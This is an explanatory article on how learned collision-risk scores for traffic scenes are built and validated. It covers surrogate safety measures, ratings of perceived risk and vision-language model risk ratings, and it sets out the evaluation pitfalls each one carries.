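# Learned collision-risk scores for traffic scenes: how they are built and how they are validated

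## What a collision-risk score is and why its truth is hard to observe

A learned collision-risk score is a number that a trained model assigns to a traffic scene to express how close the scene is to a collision. Automated vehicles can use it to warn a driver, brake or choose between planned paths, and engineers can use it to find dangerous stretches in long driving records. The idea is older than machine learning. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of traffic conflicts, as distinct from accidents, to work that General Motors made popular in 1968 and to methods that Hayward, Hydén and Allen developed in the 1970s. The formulas that grew out of this work are called surrogate safety measures, which are quantities computed from motion that stand in for crash risk because crashes are rare. A learned score replaces the formula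 with a model fitted to data, or adds such a model on top of it, but in both cases nobody can observe the true risk of a single moment on the road.

### One function, three kinds of output

A collision-risk score is a function that takes a traffic scene at one moment and returns a single value on some scale. The scene is described by the positions, speeds and headings of the road users, and possibly by the road layout, the weather or camera images. Researchers usually score it from the point of view of one vehicle, the ego vehicle. Many formulas handle only two road users at a time, so a busy scene needs a rule for combining the pairs. Westhofen and colleagues suggest taking the maximum over all pairs that include the ego vehicle. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the chances that nothing goes wrong with each neighbour and subtracts the product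 from 1. With three neighbours at a risk of 0.1 each, the maximum is 0.1 and the combined figure is about 0.27. Because the combined figure rises with the number of neighbours, Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only in scenes that contain the same road users.

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes the output as the likelihood of an impending collision. A model may express this likelihood as a probability, as a number that rises with the probability, or as a category. These forms have different meanings, though they are easily confused.

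A collision probability of 0.02 means that about two in a hundred such scenes end in a collision within a stated time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, take this probability as the ideal target but argue that a warning system doesn't need it, because an alarm works as long as more dangerous scenes get higher scores, whatever the values are. That is right for an alarm with a threshold. But a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, may have to weigh a small chance of collision against a long wait at a junction, and it can't do that from a ranking of scenes alone.

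Categories such as "low" and "high" require someone to choose cut-off points. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of encounters between cars and e-scooters, divides the time left before contact into a safe zone above 2 seconds, an attention zone from 2 seconds down to 1, and an alert zone from 1 second down. Times of 2.1 and 2.0 seconds therefore get different labels, while 1.9 and 1.1 seconds get the same one.

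The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because engineers often use it to mean the chance of harm multiplied by its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) weights collisions by their kinetic energy, and its values peak at about 330,000 for a head-on case and 310,000 for a rear-end case. Values that large are clearly not probabilities, but a severity-weighted score mapped to the range 0 to 1 would look like one. Jiao and colleagues leave severity out because they hold that every collision should be avoided.

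### The hand-written measures

*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) sorts surrogate safety measures into families that use time, deceleration or energy. Most of the formulas that researchers test learned scores against come from the time and deceleration families.

The best-known measure is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972 as the time until two vehicles collide if both keep their present course and speed. When one car follows another in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 s. If the gap is constant or growing, TTC is infinite.

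The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the smallest constant deceleration that prevents contact. If the follower in the example brakes evenly until it matches the leader's speed, its closing speed falls from 10 m/s to zero, averaging 5 m/s. At that average it closes the 20 m gap in 4 s, so the required deceleration is 10/4 = 2.5 m/s². In general, DRAC is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, which matches the formula of Westhofen and colleagues when the leader's speed is constant.

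Some papers define DRAC differently. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the speed difference divided by the closing time, and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) gives the formula without the factor of 2. If the closing time is the TTC, both versions give 5 m/s² for the example scene. Braking that hard would leave 10 m to spare, so 5 m/s² is more than the minimum needed to avoid a collision. The difference matters when DRAC is compared with a threshold. The electric-vehicle study counts a moment as critical when DRAC exceeds a limit, and tries seven limits from 2.0 to 5.0 m/s². With the factor of 2, the example scene has a DRAC of 2.5 m/s² and exceeds one of these limits. Without it, the DRAC is 5 m/s² and exceeds six.

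Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the area at 12.0 s and a car enters it at 13.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. The calculation needs no assumption about anyone's speed. But PET can be calculated only after the encounter is over (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*), so it is useless for a live warning.

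One-dimensional TTC suits car-following and often fails where vehicles turn or cross, so researchers have written versions for movement in two dimensions. Jiao and colleagues test their learned score against four of them:

- Two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the lengthwise and the sideways TTC.
- Anticipated collision time is the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which they close in.
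- Time advantage is PET predicted in advance, on the assumption that neither road user changes its behaviour.
- The emergency index is the intensity of evasive action needed, computed from how fast the overlap between the two paths changes.

The name "two-dimensional TTC" also refers to a different calculation. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) represents two vehicles as rectangles, draws a line from each corner of one in the direction of the relative velocity, and measures the distance along each line to the other rectangle. It repeats this with the vehicles swapped, then divides the shortest distance by the relative speed to get the TTC.

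Salah and colleagues reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of encounter. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe that many events with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely. They add that researchers disagree on which values of TTC, the most popular measure, indicate danger, unless the value is very low. They conclude that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

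### What the number assumes about reactions

A TTC of 2 s assumes that nobody reacts, while a DRAC of 2.5 m/s² assumes that the follower brakes immediately. Real drivers brake after a delay. If the driver in the example needs one second to respond, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s². After a second and a half, the required deceleration is 10 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The same scene can therefore be rated mildly dangerous or nearly hopeless, depending on the assumed reaction time.

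Assuming that nobody reacts can overstate risk. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) gives the example of a collision predicted ten seconds ahead by assuming constant speed. Any change in speed during those ten seconds, deliberate or accidental, prevents the collision. A long time to collision (TTC) is therefore a weak predictor of whether a crash will follow.

It can also understate risk, because the other driver may do something new. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) examined 745,540 frames of car-following from aerial footage of an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them the follower was no faster than its leader, so TTC was infinite and DRAC was zero. The paper then assumed that the leader brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower keeps its current acceleration for one second before braking equally hard. Under that assumption, 7.6% of the frames with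 infinite TTC led to a collision. For example, if two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s with 15 m between them, the leader stops after 33 m, which gives the follower 48 m to stop. The follower needs 53 m, because it covers 20 m before its driver reacts and another 33 m while braking. The 7.6% figure assumes that the leader brakes hard, which leaders seldom do, and turning it into a probability of collision would require knowing how often they do.

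Westhofen and colleagues describe worst-case TTC, the most cautious variant, as the shortest time to contact over all the trajectories the two road users could take. A small value may therefore reflect a manoeuvre that no reasonable driver would attempt.

de Gelder and colleagues write the dependence on reactions out as an equation. Let x be the present situation, y one way in which the surrounding traffic may develop over the next seconds, and C a crash. Then

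P(C | x) = ∫ P(C | x, y) p(y | x) dy.

The first factor is the probability of a crash if a given future occurs, which de Gelder and colleagues estimate by simulating a driver or an automated driving system responding to that future. The second factor, p(y | x), is how likely each future is given x, which they estimate from recorded traffic. A more attentive simulated driver yields a lower risk for the same x. The collision probability therefore depends on the assumed driver and the assumed population of other road users as well as the scene, so two scores for the same scene may differ without either being wrong.

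### From ordinary passages to crashes

Even with the driver and the traffic fixed, the true risk of a collision cannot be observed. If a moment carries a 1% chance of collision, the recording shows only one outcome, and 99 times in 100 that outcome is no collision. Luo and colleagues add that some vehicles avoid contact only because others respond in time, so a manoeuvre can be dangerous even when no collision is recorded. According to de Gelder and colleagues, risk has no known ground truth, which makes an objective comparison of two measures "very difficult, if not impossible". They instead check whether a score follows the trends that one would expect.

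One could instead collect many similar scenes and count the collisions, but someone would have to decide which scenes are similar, and collisions would accumulate very slowly. De Gelder and colleagues report 6.7 million crashes in the United States in 2018, about 1.3 per million kilometres driven. At an average of 50 km/h and ten frames a second, that is roughly one crash per 550 million frames.

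Researchers therefore turn to events that are less serious and more common. This approach is based on Hydén's safety pyramid, in which each level is rarer than the one below it. The lowest level consists of undisturbed passages, in which road users drive independently of each other. The next consists of interactions, in which they adjust to one another while keeping a comfortable distance. A conflict, or potential collision, arises when two road users come too close to interact safely. The event is a near-crash if someone perceives the danger and takes successful evasive action, and a crash if the action fails or nobody takes any.

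The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) provides working definitions for the upper levels. It equipped more than 3,300 participants' vehicles in six US states between 2010 and 2013 to record everyday, unscripted driving, known as naturalistic driving data. As Jiao and colleagues summarise the definitions, a near-crash is any circumstance that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, by anyone involved, to avoid a crash. A crash is any contact that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, or any unplanned departure from the road in which at least one tyre leaves the paved surface. The dataset contains 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes.

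These definitions affect what a score can learn and what its validation can prove. If a driver looking at a phone misses a pedestrian by luck, and neither of them takes evasive action, the event fits neither category. A nervous driver who brakes hard with plenty of room may produce something that looks like a near-crash. The pyramid also rests on the assumption, stated openly by Jiao and colleagues, that potential collisions both precede crashes and develop from interactions that were previously safe. If some crashes develop differently, near-crashes are a poor guide to them.

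### What a model takes as input

The most compact input is a list of motion features for a pair of road users. Li, Zhong and colleagues adopt a set of 13 numbers from Jiao and colleagues: the dimensions and speeds of the two vehicles, their relative speed, the other vehicle's heading and direction, and the gap. Hand-written measures use the same kind of information, so comparing them with a model that uses this list is fair. The list leaves out all other road users. In some of their models, Jiao and colleagues add weather, lighting, road surface and the preceding 2.5 seconds of motion.

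A scene graph includes the other road users by representing each one as a node and each relation between two of them as a link. A neural network then passes information along the links. *hia-gat* (2026) uses such a network to predict risk on freeways frame by frame. Its labels come from TTC for rear-end conflicts and from a second formula for sideswipes, so the network is trained to match hand-written measures. High accuracy shows that it can predict what these formulas will give, but doesn't show how well the formulas track crashes.

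Scoring risk from video doesn't require measured positions, and video may contain cues that a list of speeds does not, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Researchers have trained networks on dashcam clips of accidents to predict collisions. The difficulty is that, as Li, Zhong and colleagues note, a label for a whole clip applies equally to every frame, so a frame from several seconds before the impact is labeled as just as dangerous as the impact itself.

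Other models predict which parts of the road other vehicles will occupy over the next few seconds and check the ego vehicle's intended path against that forecast. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) keeps risk values on a grid over the road and scores a planned trajectory by multiplying the risk at each step by the distance covered in that step, then adding up the results. Errors in the forecast carry over into the score. Li, Zhong and colleagues note that developers usually train forecasting models to be accurate on average, whereas risk depends on the rare cases.

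Finally, a model can use the planner's internal state, meaning the values inside the neural network that chooses the path. This ties the score to one planner. Luo and colleagues avoid this by using only the trajectories, so they can apply the same score to four different planners.

### How researchers grade a score

Since no one knows the true risk of each frame, tests work with events whose outcome is known. They can examine two separate qualities.

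Discrimination is how well a score ranks dangerous scenes above safe ones, whatever its absolute values. Calibration is whether the stated risks match how often collisions happen, so that 10% of the scenes given a 10% risk end in a collision. A score can have either property without the other. If three scenes have true risks of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, a model that scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 ranks them correctly but overstates each risk by a factor of hundreds. A model that gives every scene the average crash rate is well calibrated but does not rank them.

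Most published tests measure discrimination, which is how well a score separates dangerous samples from safe ones. The tester picks a threshold and treats every score above it as an alarm. Recall is the share of dangerous samples that set off the alarm, the false positive rate is the share of safe samples that do so, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous samples but usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, called the AUPRC, summarizes performance in one number, with a maximum of 1. A score that assigns values at random has an AUPRC close to the share of dangerous samples in the test. Jiao and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.90 for their basic model on a test in which that share is 41%, so the baseline for comparison is about 0.41.

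Because a missed collision does far more harm than a needless alarm, Jiao et al. and Li, Zhong et al. also report separate results restricted to thresholds that catch at least 80% or 90% of the dangerous events.

An alarm must also come early enough. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the impact, or the closest approach in a near-crash. Jiao and colleagues count the share of alarms that come at least 1.5 s ahead, since drivers typically need 1 to 1.3 s to respond to an obstacle. Li, Zhong and colleagues measure lead time from the first time the score crosses the threshold, while Jiao and colleagues measure it from the last crossing before the impact. If a score crosses the threshold 6 s before the impact, drops back below it, and crosses again at 2 s, the lead time is 6 s under the first rule and 2 s under the second. Because a permanent alarm would have the longest lead time, Li,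 Zhong and colleagues accept only thresholds at which at least 90% of alarms are correct.

All of these tests share a problem because danger is rare. The main test of Jiao and colleagues contains 2,591 dangerous samples and 3,777 safe ones. On this test, an alarm with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would go off correctly about 2,332 times and wrongly about 189 times, for a precision of about 92%. In traffic where one sample in 10,000 is dangerous, a million samples would include 100 dangerous ones, and the same alarm would detect 90 of them. It would also go off for 5% of the 999,900 safe samples, or nearly 50,000 times. Its precision would fall to about 0.2%, or one correct alarm in more than 550.

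The alarm has the same recall and false positive rate in both cases, and only the mixture of samples differs. If each sample is a five-second stretch of driving, the driver hears 36 false alarms an hour and meets one real danger about every 14 hours. The figure of one in 10,000 is illustrative and probably too high. If the danger period before each crash lasts five seconds, the American crash rate given above implies that about one moment in 11 million is dangerous, though counting near-crashes and unreported bumps would raise that share.

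If one in 10,000 samples is dangerous, an alarm that catches 90% of the dangerous ones would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, instead of 5%, for half of its alarms to be correct. A test with 3,777 safe samples cannot confirm such a low rate, because the expected number of false alarms would be only about a third.

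## Scores learned from human ratings of danger

Crashes are rare, but a person can rate the danger of any scene within seconds, so some researchers train models on ratings of perceived risk, the danger that people report feeling or seeing. They also give other reasons for using perceived risk. Yu, Malawade and colleagues (2020), in *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions*, point out that drivers avoid manoeuvres that seem risky to them, so perceived risk already governs how people drive. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, add that perceived risk determines whether people accept, trust and use an automated vehicle.

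Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *ROADSCENE2VEC* that perceived risk may capture the context of a scene better than objective methods do. They cite studies in which drivers' assessments of risk were inversely related to accidents. That relation makes sense when comparing drivers, since someone who sees more danger may drive more carefully and crash less. But a risk score compares scenes, so it needs the scenes people rate as dangerous to be the ones where crashes are likely.

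### From video to a scene graph

Yu and colleagues' model classifies video clips of lane changes as risky or safe. An object detector finds the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in each frame. The software then converts the frame into a view from above, which gives each object's approximate position relative to the ego vehicle and the lanes.

Fixed rules turn these positions into a scene graph with three kinds of links. Distance links come in five grades, from "near collision" (within 4 feet, or 1.2 m) to "visible" (within 25 feet, or 7.6 m). Direction links such as "front left" connect objects within 16 feet of each other. Lane links assign each vehicle to the left, middle or right lane, and a car that straddles two lanes gets a link to both.

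The graph contains no speeds, so the model can detect an approaching car only from links that change between frames. The graph also has no distance or direction links beyond 7.6 m, so a car 20 m behind another, with a time to collision of 2 s, would be connected to it only through the lane links.

A graph neural network then processes the graph. Each node starts as a code for its type, such as car or lane, and the network updates it from its neighbours:

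h_v(new) = Φ_0 h_v + Σ_r (1/|N_r(v)|) Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} Φ_r h_u.

Here h_v is the list of numbers that describes node v, r is a kind of link, N_r(v) is the set of nodes joined to v by links of that kind, and each Φ is a learned matrix. Each kind of link has its own matrix, so a car at "near collision" distance can affect the ego vehicle's node differently from one that is "visible". The best version of the model applies the update twice, so information can travel across two links.

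An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each part of the input, keeps the highest-scoring half of the nodes. The network adds these up into a single list of numbers for the frame. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one frame to the next, processes the frames in order. A second attention layer weights the frames, and a final layer classifies the whole clip as "risky" or "safe".

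### What the accuracy figures mean

Human annotators scored each clip from −2 for the safest lane changes to 2 for highly risky ones. Yu and colleagues averaged the scores and labelled a clip risky if the average was above 0. They don't report how many annotators took part or how closely the annotators agreed, and averaging hides any disagreement. For example, a clip scored 2, 2, −2 and −2 is labelled safe because its average is 0, while a clip scored 1, 0, 0 and 0 is labelled risky.

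Most of the clips came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and 571 were real clips from the Honda Driving Dataset. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained an earlier image-based network, which colours in the vehicles in each frame and passes the frames to an image network and an LSTM. On 1,043 simulated clips, the graph model matched the annotators' label in 95.8% of test cases, and the image-based network did so in about 91%. When the simulator supplied exact positions, the graph model reached 96.4%.

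The gap was wider on a set of 96 clips, where the graph model reached 91.8%. The paper gives the image-based network's result on this set as 71.2% in one place and 78.2% in another. Each test used only about 29 clips, although averaging over ten random splits makes the result steadier.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see what each contributed. With neither the graph network nor the LSTM, accuracy was 76.2%. The LSTM alone raised it to 86.7%, the graph network alone to 91.0%, and the two together to 94.3%. Attention over the frames added less than one percentage point. Much of the information the model needed to reproduce the ratings therefore came from the relations between road users.

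In the most practical test, models trained only on simulated clips had to classify the 571 real ones. The graph model averaged 87.8% accuracy and the image-based network 70.3%. Malawade and colleagues report that only 17.25% of the real clips were risky, so a program that called every clip safe would be right 82.75% of the time. The graph model beat that baseline by about five points, while the image-based network did worse than it.

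The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a fairer measure for such uneven data. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen risky clip above a randomly chosen safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. Malawade and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 for a graph model trained and tested on the real clips, so the model is good at separating the clips annotators rated risky from those they rated safe. They give no AUC for the models transferred from simulation.

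Roadscene2vec is open-source software for building such models. It extracts scene graphs from camera images or the CARLA driving simulator, lets users change the objects, links and distance thresholds, and includes a labelling tool that can average several people's scores. It also has a second type of graph network and two image-based networks for comparison.

The new comparisons make the advantage of graphs less certain. On the set of 1,043 clips, the image-based network that had scored about 91% in the first paper scored 77.4%, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 90.5%. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the choice of image network and how it is trained. Malawade and colleagues also had the models predict, frame by frame, whether a collision was coming. The graph model did best on simulated clips, but on the real clips ResNet-50 was right 73.4% of the time and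 the graph model 69.2%, even though the graph model was better at reproducing ratings of risk.

### How perceived risk changes within a scene

A single label for a clip does not show when the danger arose. Some researchers therefore ask people to rate video as it plays. Huang and colleagues had 20 drivers watch 113 clips on three screens while holding down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) used a similar set-up with 42 people and a scale from 0 to 4, and kept the session under 30 minutes because attention fades. (Ratings of single images, which other researchers use to test vision-language models, leave out how a scene develops.)

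Continuous ratings are hard to collect from thousands of people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, instead collected one number per clip and inferred the course of perceived risk in between. Their online study used 105 simulated motorway events of four types:

- a car ahead of the automated vehicle brakes hard;
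- a car merges in front of it and then brakes hard;
- a car in the next lane moves towards it, sometimes hesitating or turning back;
- the automated vehicle itself merges into dense traffic.

He et al. cut each event into six-second clips, and participants rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. The final data contain 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people.

Many different curves would fit a handful of such maxima, so the method restricts the shape. It assumes that each scripted manoeuvre, such as the start of braking, sets off a response that rises quickly and fades slowly. In the simplest case, perceived risk at time t is

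r(t) = b(t) + Σ_i w_i k_i(t − τ_i),

where b(t) is a baseline, τ_i is the scripted time of manoeuvre i, k_i is the shape of the response and w_i is its strength. The method chooses the baseline and the strengths so that the highest point of r(t) within each clip comes close to the participant's rating. When several manoeuvres overlap, a smooth version of the maximum replaces the sum.

The response shapes came from a separate driving-simulator study in which 25 people squeezed a pressure-sensitive handset to show how much risk they felt. He and colleagues held back nine events from that study for testing. They reduced each handset recording to three maxima, reconstructed the curve from them, and compared it with the original. The typical error was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. All nine events involved a car that merged and then braked, so the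 test covers only one of the four event types.

The curves show differences in perceived risk that a single rating misses. In one clip, the automated vehicle followed another car closely throughout. In a second, the car ahead braked suddenly. Peak perceived risk was almost the same, at 5.41 and 5.11, but the average over the clip was 5.41 in the first and 2.78 in the second.

He and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curve from 36 measures of motion and tested it on events not used in training. Its average error was 0.51 points. Two existing formulas for perceived risk, fitted to the same training events, had much larger errors. The error was 1.62 points for a formula based on how hard a collision would be to avoid, and 2.12 for the driver risk field, which describes how much a driver worries about each spot on the road ahead. The network may have done better partly because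 it learned to predict curves whose general shape the method had fixed in advance, whereas the formulas can produce other shapes.

The network also gave more weight to closing speed and the braking needed to avoid contact while perceived risk was rising, and to the remaining gap and the vehicles' speeds while it was falling.

### Combining perception with physics

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, use a model of perception to search long recordings for dangerous scenes. They multiply a modified driver risk field by a second term, which grows with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and with the difference in speed. The field weakens with distance ahead and to the side, and reaches further at higher speeds. The product is high when a fast vehicle is somewhere a driver would worry about.

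Computing this product for every frame of a large archive is slow, so Xiong and colleagues trained a network to predict it for the next few seconds from past positions and a map. The network takes about 38 milliseconds per frame. Its training used no human ratings. The "perceived" half is a formula, and in its original form it was the least accurate of the three models that He and colleagues compared.

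The network learned from INTERACTION, a dataset of merges, roundabouts and junctions in several countries. Xiong and colleagues tested it on FLUID, a set of risk-labelled recordings of busy junctions with traffic lights. They do not explain how the labels were assigned. The table gives the results for the new method and four formulas. Precision in the top 1,000 is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring samples that were labelled dangerous.

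| Method | AUC | AUPRC | Precision in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| PODAR (potential damage) | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.768 |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.732 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| DRAC | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.593 |

Of the 100 samples that time headway (the time a following car needs to cover the gap ahead) ranked as most dangerous, 98 were labeled dangerous, compared with 95 for the new method. Post-encroachment time ranked samples no better than chance but had an AUPRC of 0.60, so about 60% of all samples were probably labeled dangerous. The new method's AUPRC of 0.825 is a real improvement on that baseline, but a set in which most samples are dangerous poorly represents the ordinary driving that such a tool has to search.

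### How far raters agree

High accuracy against human labels means less if people disagree about which scenes are dangerous. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) measured this disagreement for automatic emergency braking. Three people with automotive engineering backgrounds watched replays of 204 activations of the system. They used five-point scales to rate how critical the situation was, whether a collision would have followed without braking, whether a driver would have wanted the intervention, and whether it was correct overall.

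All three engineers gave the same answer in 69% to 73% of events, depending on the question. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.64 and 0.71. Researchers usually call agreement acceptable from 0.67 and strong above 0.80. The engineers saw only a view from above, without camera images, so they may have disagreed more than they would have in the car.

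The same study compared the engineers' judgments with a simple rule that counts an activation as correct if the vehicle would have hit something had it kept its acceleration constant along the path it actually took. Two of the three engineers agreed more closely, on average, with the rule than with either colleague.

When the engineers saw the rule's classifications, they disagreed mostly about the dangerous events. The rule classed 36 events as real collision threats, and in 21 of them at least one engineer was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of these 21, a tiny change in acceleration would have prevented the collision. Of the 168 events that the rule classed as false alarms, only 15 received a neutral or negative response, and all 15 were close passes of a pedestrian or another road user. Agreement over a whole dataset can therefore be high even when engineers often disagree about the dangerous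 events, because most events are clearly harmless.

Studies of perceived risk often remove disagreement between raters before they train or test a model. Huang and colleagues accepted a rating as the true label for a moment only if a large enough share of the 20 drivers had chosen it. For the other moments in the training data, they used the model's predictions as labels when its confidence was high. They tested the model only on moments when enough drivers agreed, so the reported accuracy of 87.91% does not cover the disputed moments.

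He et al. discarded a participant's ratings of an event if they correlated below 0.3 with the group average. Each of the 2,164 participants rated 84 clips, which should have produced 181,776 ratings, and about 22% of these are missing from the final data. The filter was meant to remove ratings from people who were not paying attention, but it also removes ratings from people who watched carefully and felt the danger at a different moment from everyone else.

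In *Driver-Specific Risk Recognition in Interactive Driving Scenarios using Graph Representation*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each of three drivers and took the labels from their braking instead of asking them for ratings. A clustering algorithm sorted each driver's decelerations into risk levels. It found three levels for each of two drivers and six for the third, who had the least experience. The best models matched these levels in about 82% to 96% of scenes, and the figure was lowest for the third driver. Braking is a natural sign of concern, but a driver who overlooks a hazard doesn't brake, so the method labels that scene as safe.

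### Where feeling and danger part

Even perfect agreement among raters would show only that they share a judgement, which could be wrong. Several results suggest how ratings can differ from the chance of a crash.

People weigh the severity of a possible accident heavily when they rate risk. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), participants watched real videos of minor accidents involving automated driving. Their risk ratings were much more strongly related to the expected severity of an accident (regression weight 0.770) than to its likelihood (0.299). A score trained on such ratings will resemble severity-weighted risk more than collision probability.

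Raters also give higher danger scores when they see the accident happen. In the same study, the average rating was 4.01 when the video stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident and 4.61 when it included the accident, although the scene up to that point was identical and therefore equally dangerous. This is a problem for labels that cover a whole clip. In one of the risky clips that Yu and colleagues show, the two cars collide, and the model's attention peaks in the two frames just before impact. Annotators who watched that clip to the end had seen the crash before they rated it, so a model can match their label without predicting the crash in advance.

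Ratings may also depend more on what is easy to see than on what decides the outcome. When He and colleagues varied the behaviour of the car ahead in the hard-braking events, the following distance had an effect size of 0.321 on the ratings, and how hard the car braked had one of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). Yet how hard the leader brakes can determine whether the cars collide. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the follower brakes at 8 m/s², starting one second after the leader does. At all three distances in the study (5, 15 and 25 m), the follower avoids a collision if the leader brakes at 2 m/s² but not if the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Part of the difference between the effect sizes comes from the study's design, however, because viewers could see the distance in every clip but the braking in only some.

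None of these studies checked whether scenes with higher ratings lead to more crashes, and He et al. say that they did not compare perceived risk with objective risk. High accuracy against human labels is therefore evidence that a model has learned human judgement, but not that this judgement predicts crashes.

### Why perceived risk may still matter

Defenders of perceived risk can argue that it is worth predicting for its own sake. Passengers in an automated vehicle have little control over it and often don't know why it acts as it does. If its driving frightens them, they may switch the system off, even if it is safe. Human ratings are the right standard for predicting this discomfort, and a formula that predicts crashes perfectly could still fail to predict it.

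The two goals can require very different following distances. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, an automated follower that responds in 0.2 seconds needs a gap of 4 m to avoid a collision when the leader brakes. A human who takes one second to respond needs 20 m. A passenger may well find a 5 m gap alarming whoever is driving, so a vehicle that aims at acceptable driving should leave more room than its reaction time requires. The work of He and colleagues suggests that such a vehicle should also limit both how long passengers feel uneasy and how frightened they are at the worst moment.

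The reply holds only if designers treat the score as a measure of comfort. The opposite error, in which a dangerous scene feels calm, is more serious because perceived risk alone would not make a planner slow down. A planner can avoid this by first rejecting every path whose estimated chance of collision is too high, then using perceived risk only to choose among the remaining paths.

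## Risk ratings given by vision-language models

Human ratings are slow to collect, and a network trained on them covers only the kinds of scene the raters saw. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It can rate kinds of scene that nobody has labelled, because its general training data already includes school buses, roadworks and police officers.

The main reason to use a vision-language model to rate risk is that some hazards do not show up in positions and speeds. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of situations that call for more than this data: yielding to an ambulance, obeying an officer who overrides the traffic lights and stopping for a school bus. A stationary school bus and a stationary lorry can have the same time to collision (TTC), but only the bus may have children stepping out from behind it.

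In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) study clues to hazards that are not yet visible, such as the brake lights of a car that hides an obstacle. In their recordings, the hazard comes into view a median of 1.63 seconds after the first clue, and a model could use that time if it understood the clue.

### Getting a risk level out of the model

The simplest method is prompting, which means describing the task in words and leaving the model unchanged. In *NuRisk*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) showed models a sequence of overhead diagrams of a traffic scene, half a second apart, and asked them to rate the danger of one named road user from 0 (collision) to 5 (negligible risk). When the prompt contained only the question, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the correct level in 15% of cases, about the same as guessing among the six levels. When the prompt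 also explained the safety measures and their thresholds, accuracy rose to 33%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding worked examples gave 32%, and the average response time grew from 46 to 107 seconds.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of questions and correct answers. Gao and colleagues used 50,000 pairs to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They kept its original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. The training teaches the model to assign a high probability to each word of the correct answer, including the distances and times that lead to the rating.

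Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 14% to 41% and reduced its average error from 1.87 levels to 1.01. But its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones, fell from 0.51 to 0.28, compared with 0.89 for the prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash. The drop in kappa is hard to reconcile with the smaller average error. If the kappa values are right, the fine-tuned model picks the exact level more often but is worse at ranking scenes by danger, which an alarm needs to do.

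A third method puts motion and depth into words before the model assesses risk. In *DriveSafe* (2026), Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues compute how each part of the picture moves between frames, where the lanes run and how far away each object is. A language model combines these cues with a general description of the video into one paragraph. From that paragraph, it predicts whether there is a risk, which object causes it and which keywords describe it. A fixed table then converts the keywords into advice such as "slow down" or "yield".

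Artham and colleagues tested DriveSafe and three general vision-language models on DRAMA, a collection of about 17,000 driving clips with descriptions of the risky object. The general models led to the right advice in 13% to 19% of cases, compared with 23% for DriveSafe without fine-tuning and 53% with it. The fine-tuned version also located the risky object in 74.8% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier method.

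In the keyword counts that Artham and colleagues list, about 60% of the instances are "stop". If the test clips have the same mix, a program that always advised stopping would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 53% for DriveSafe.

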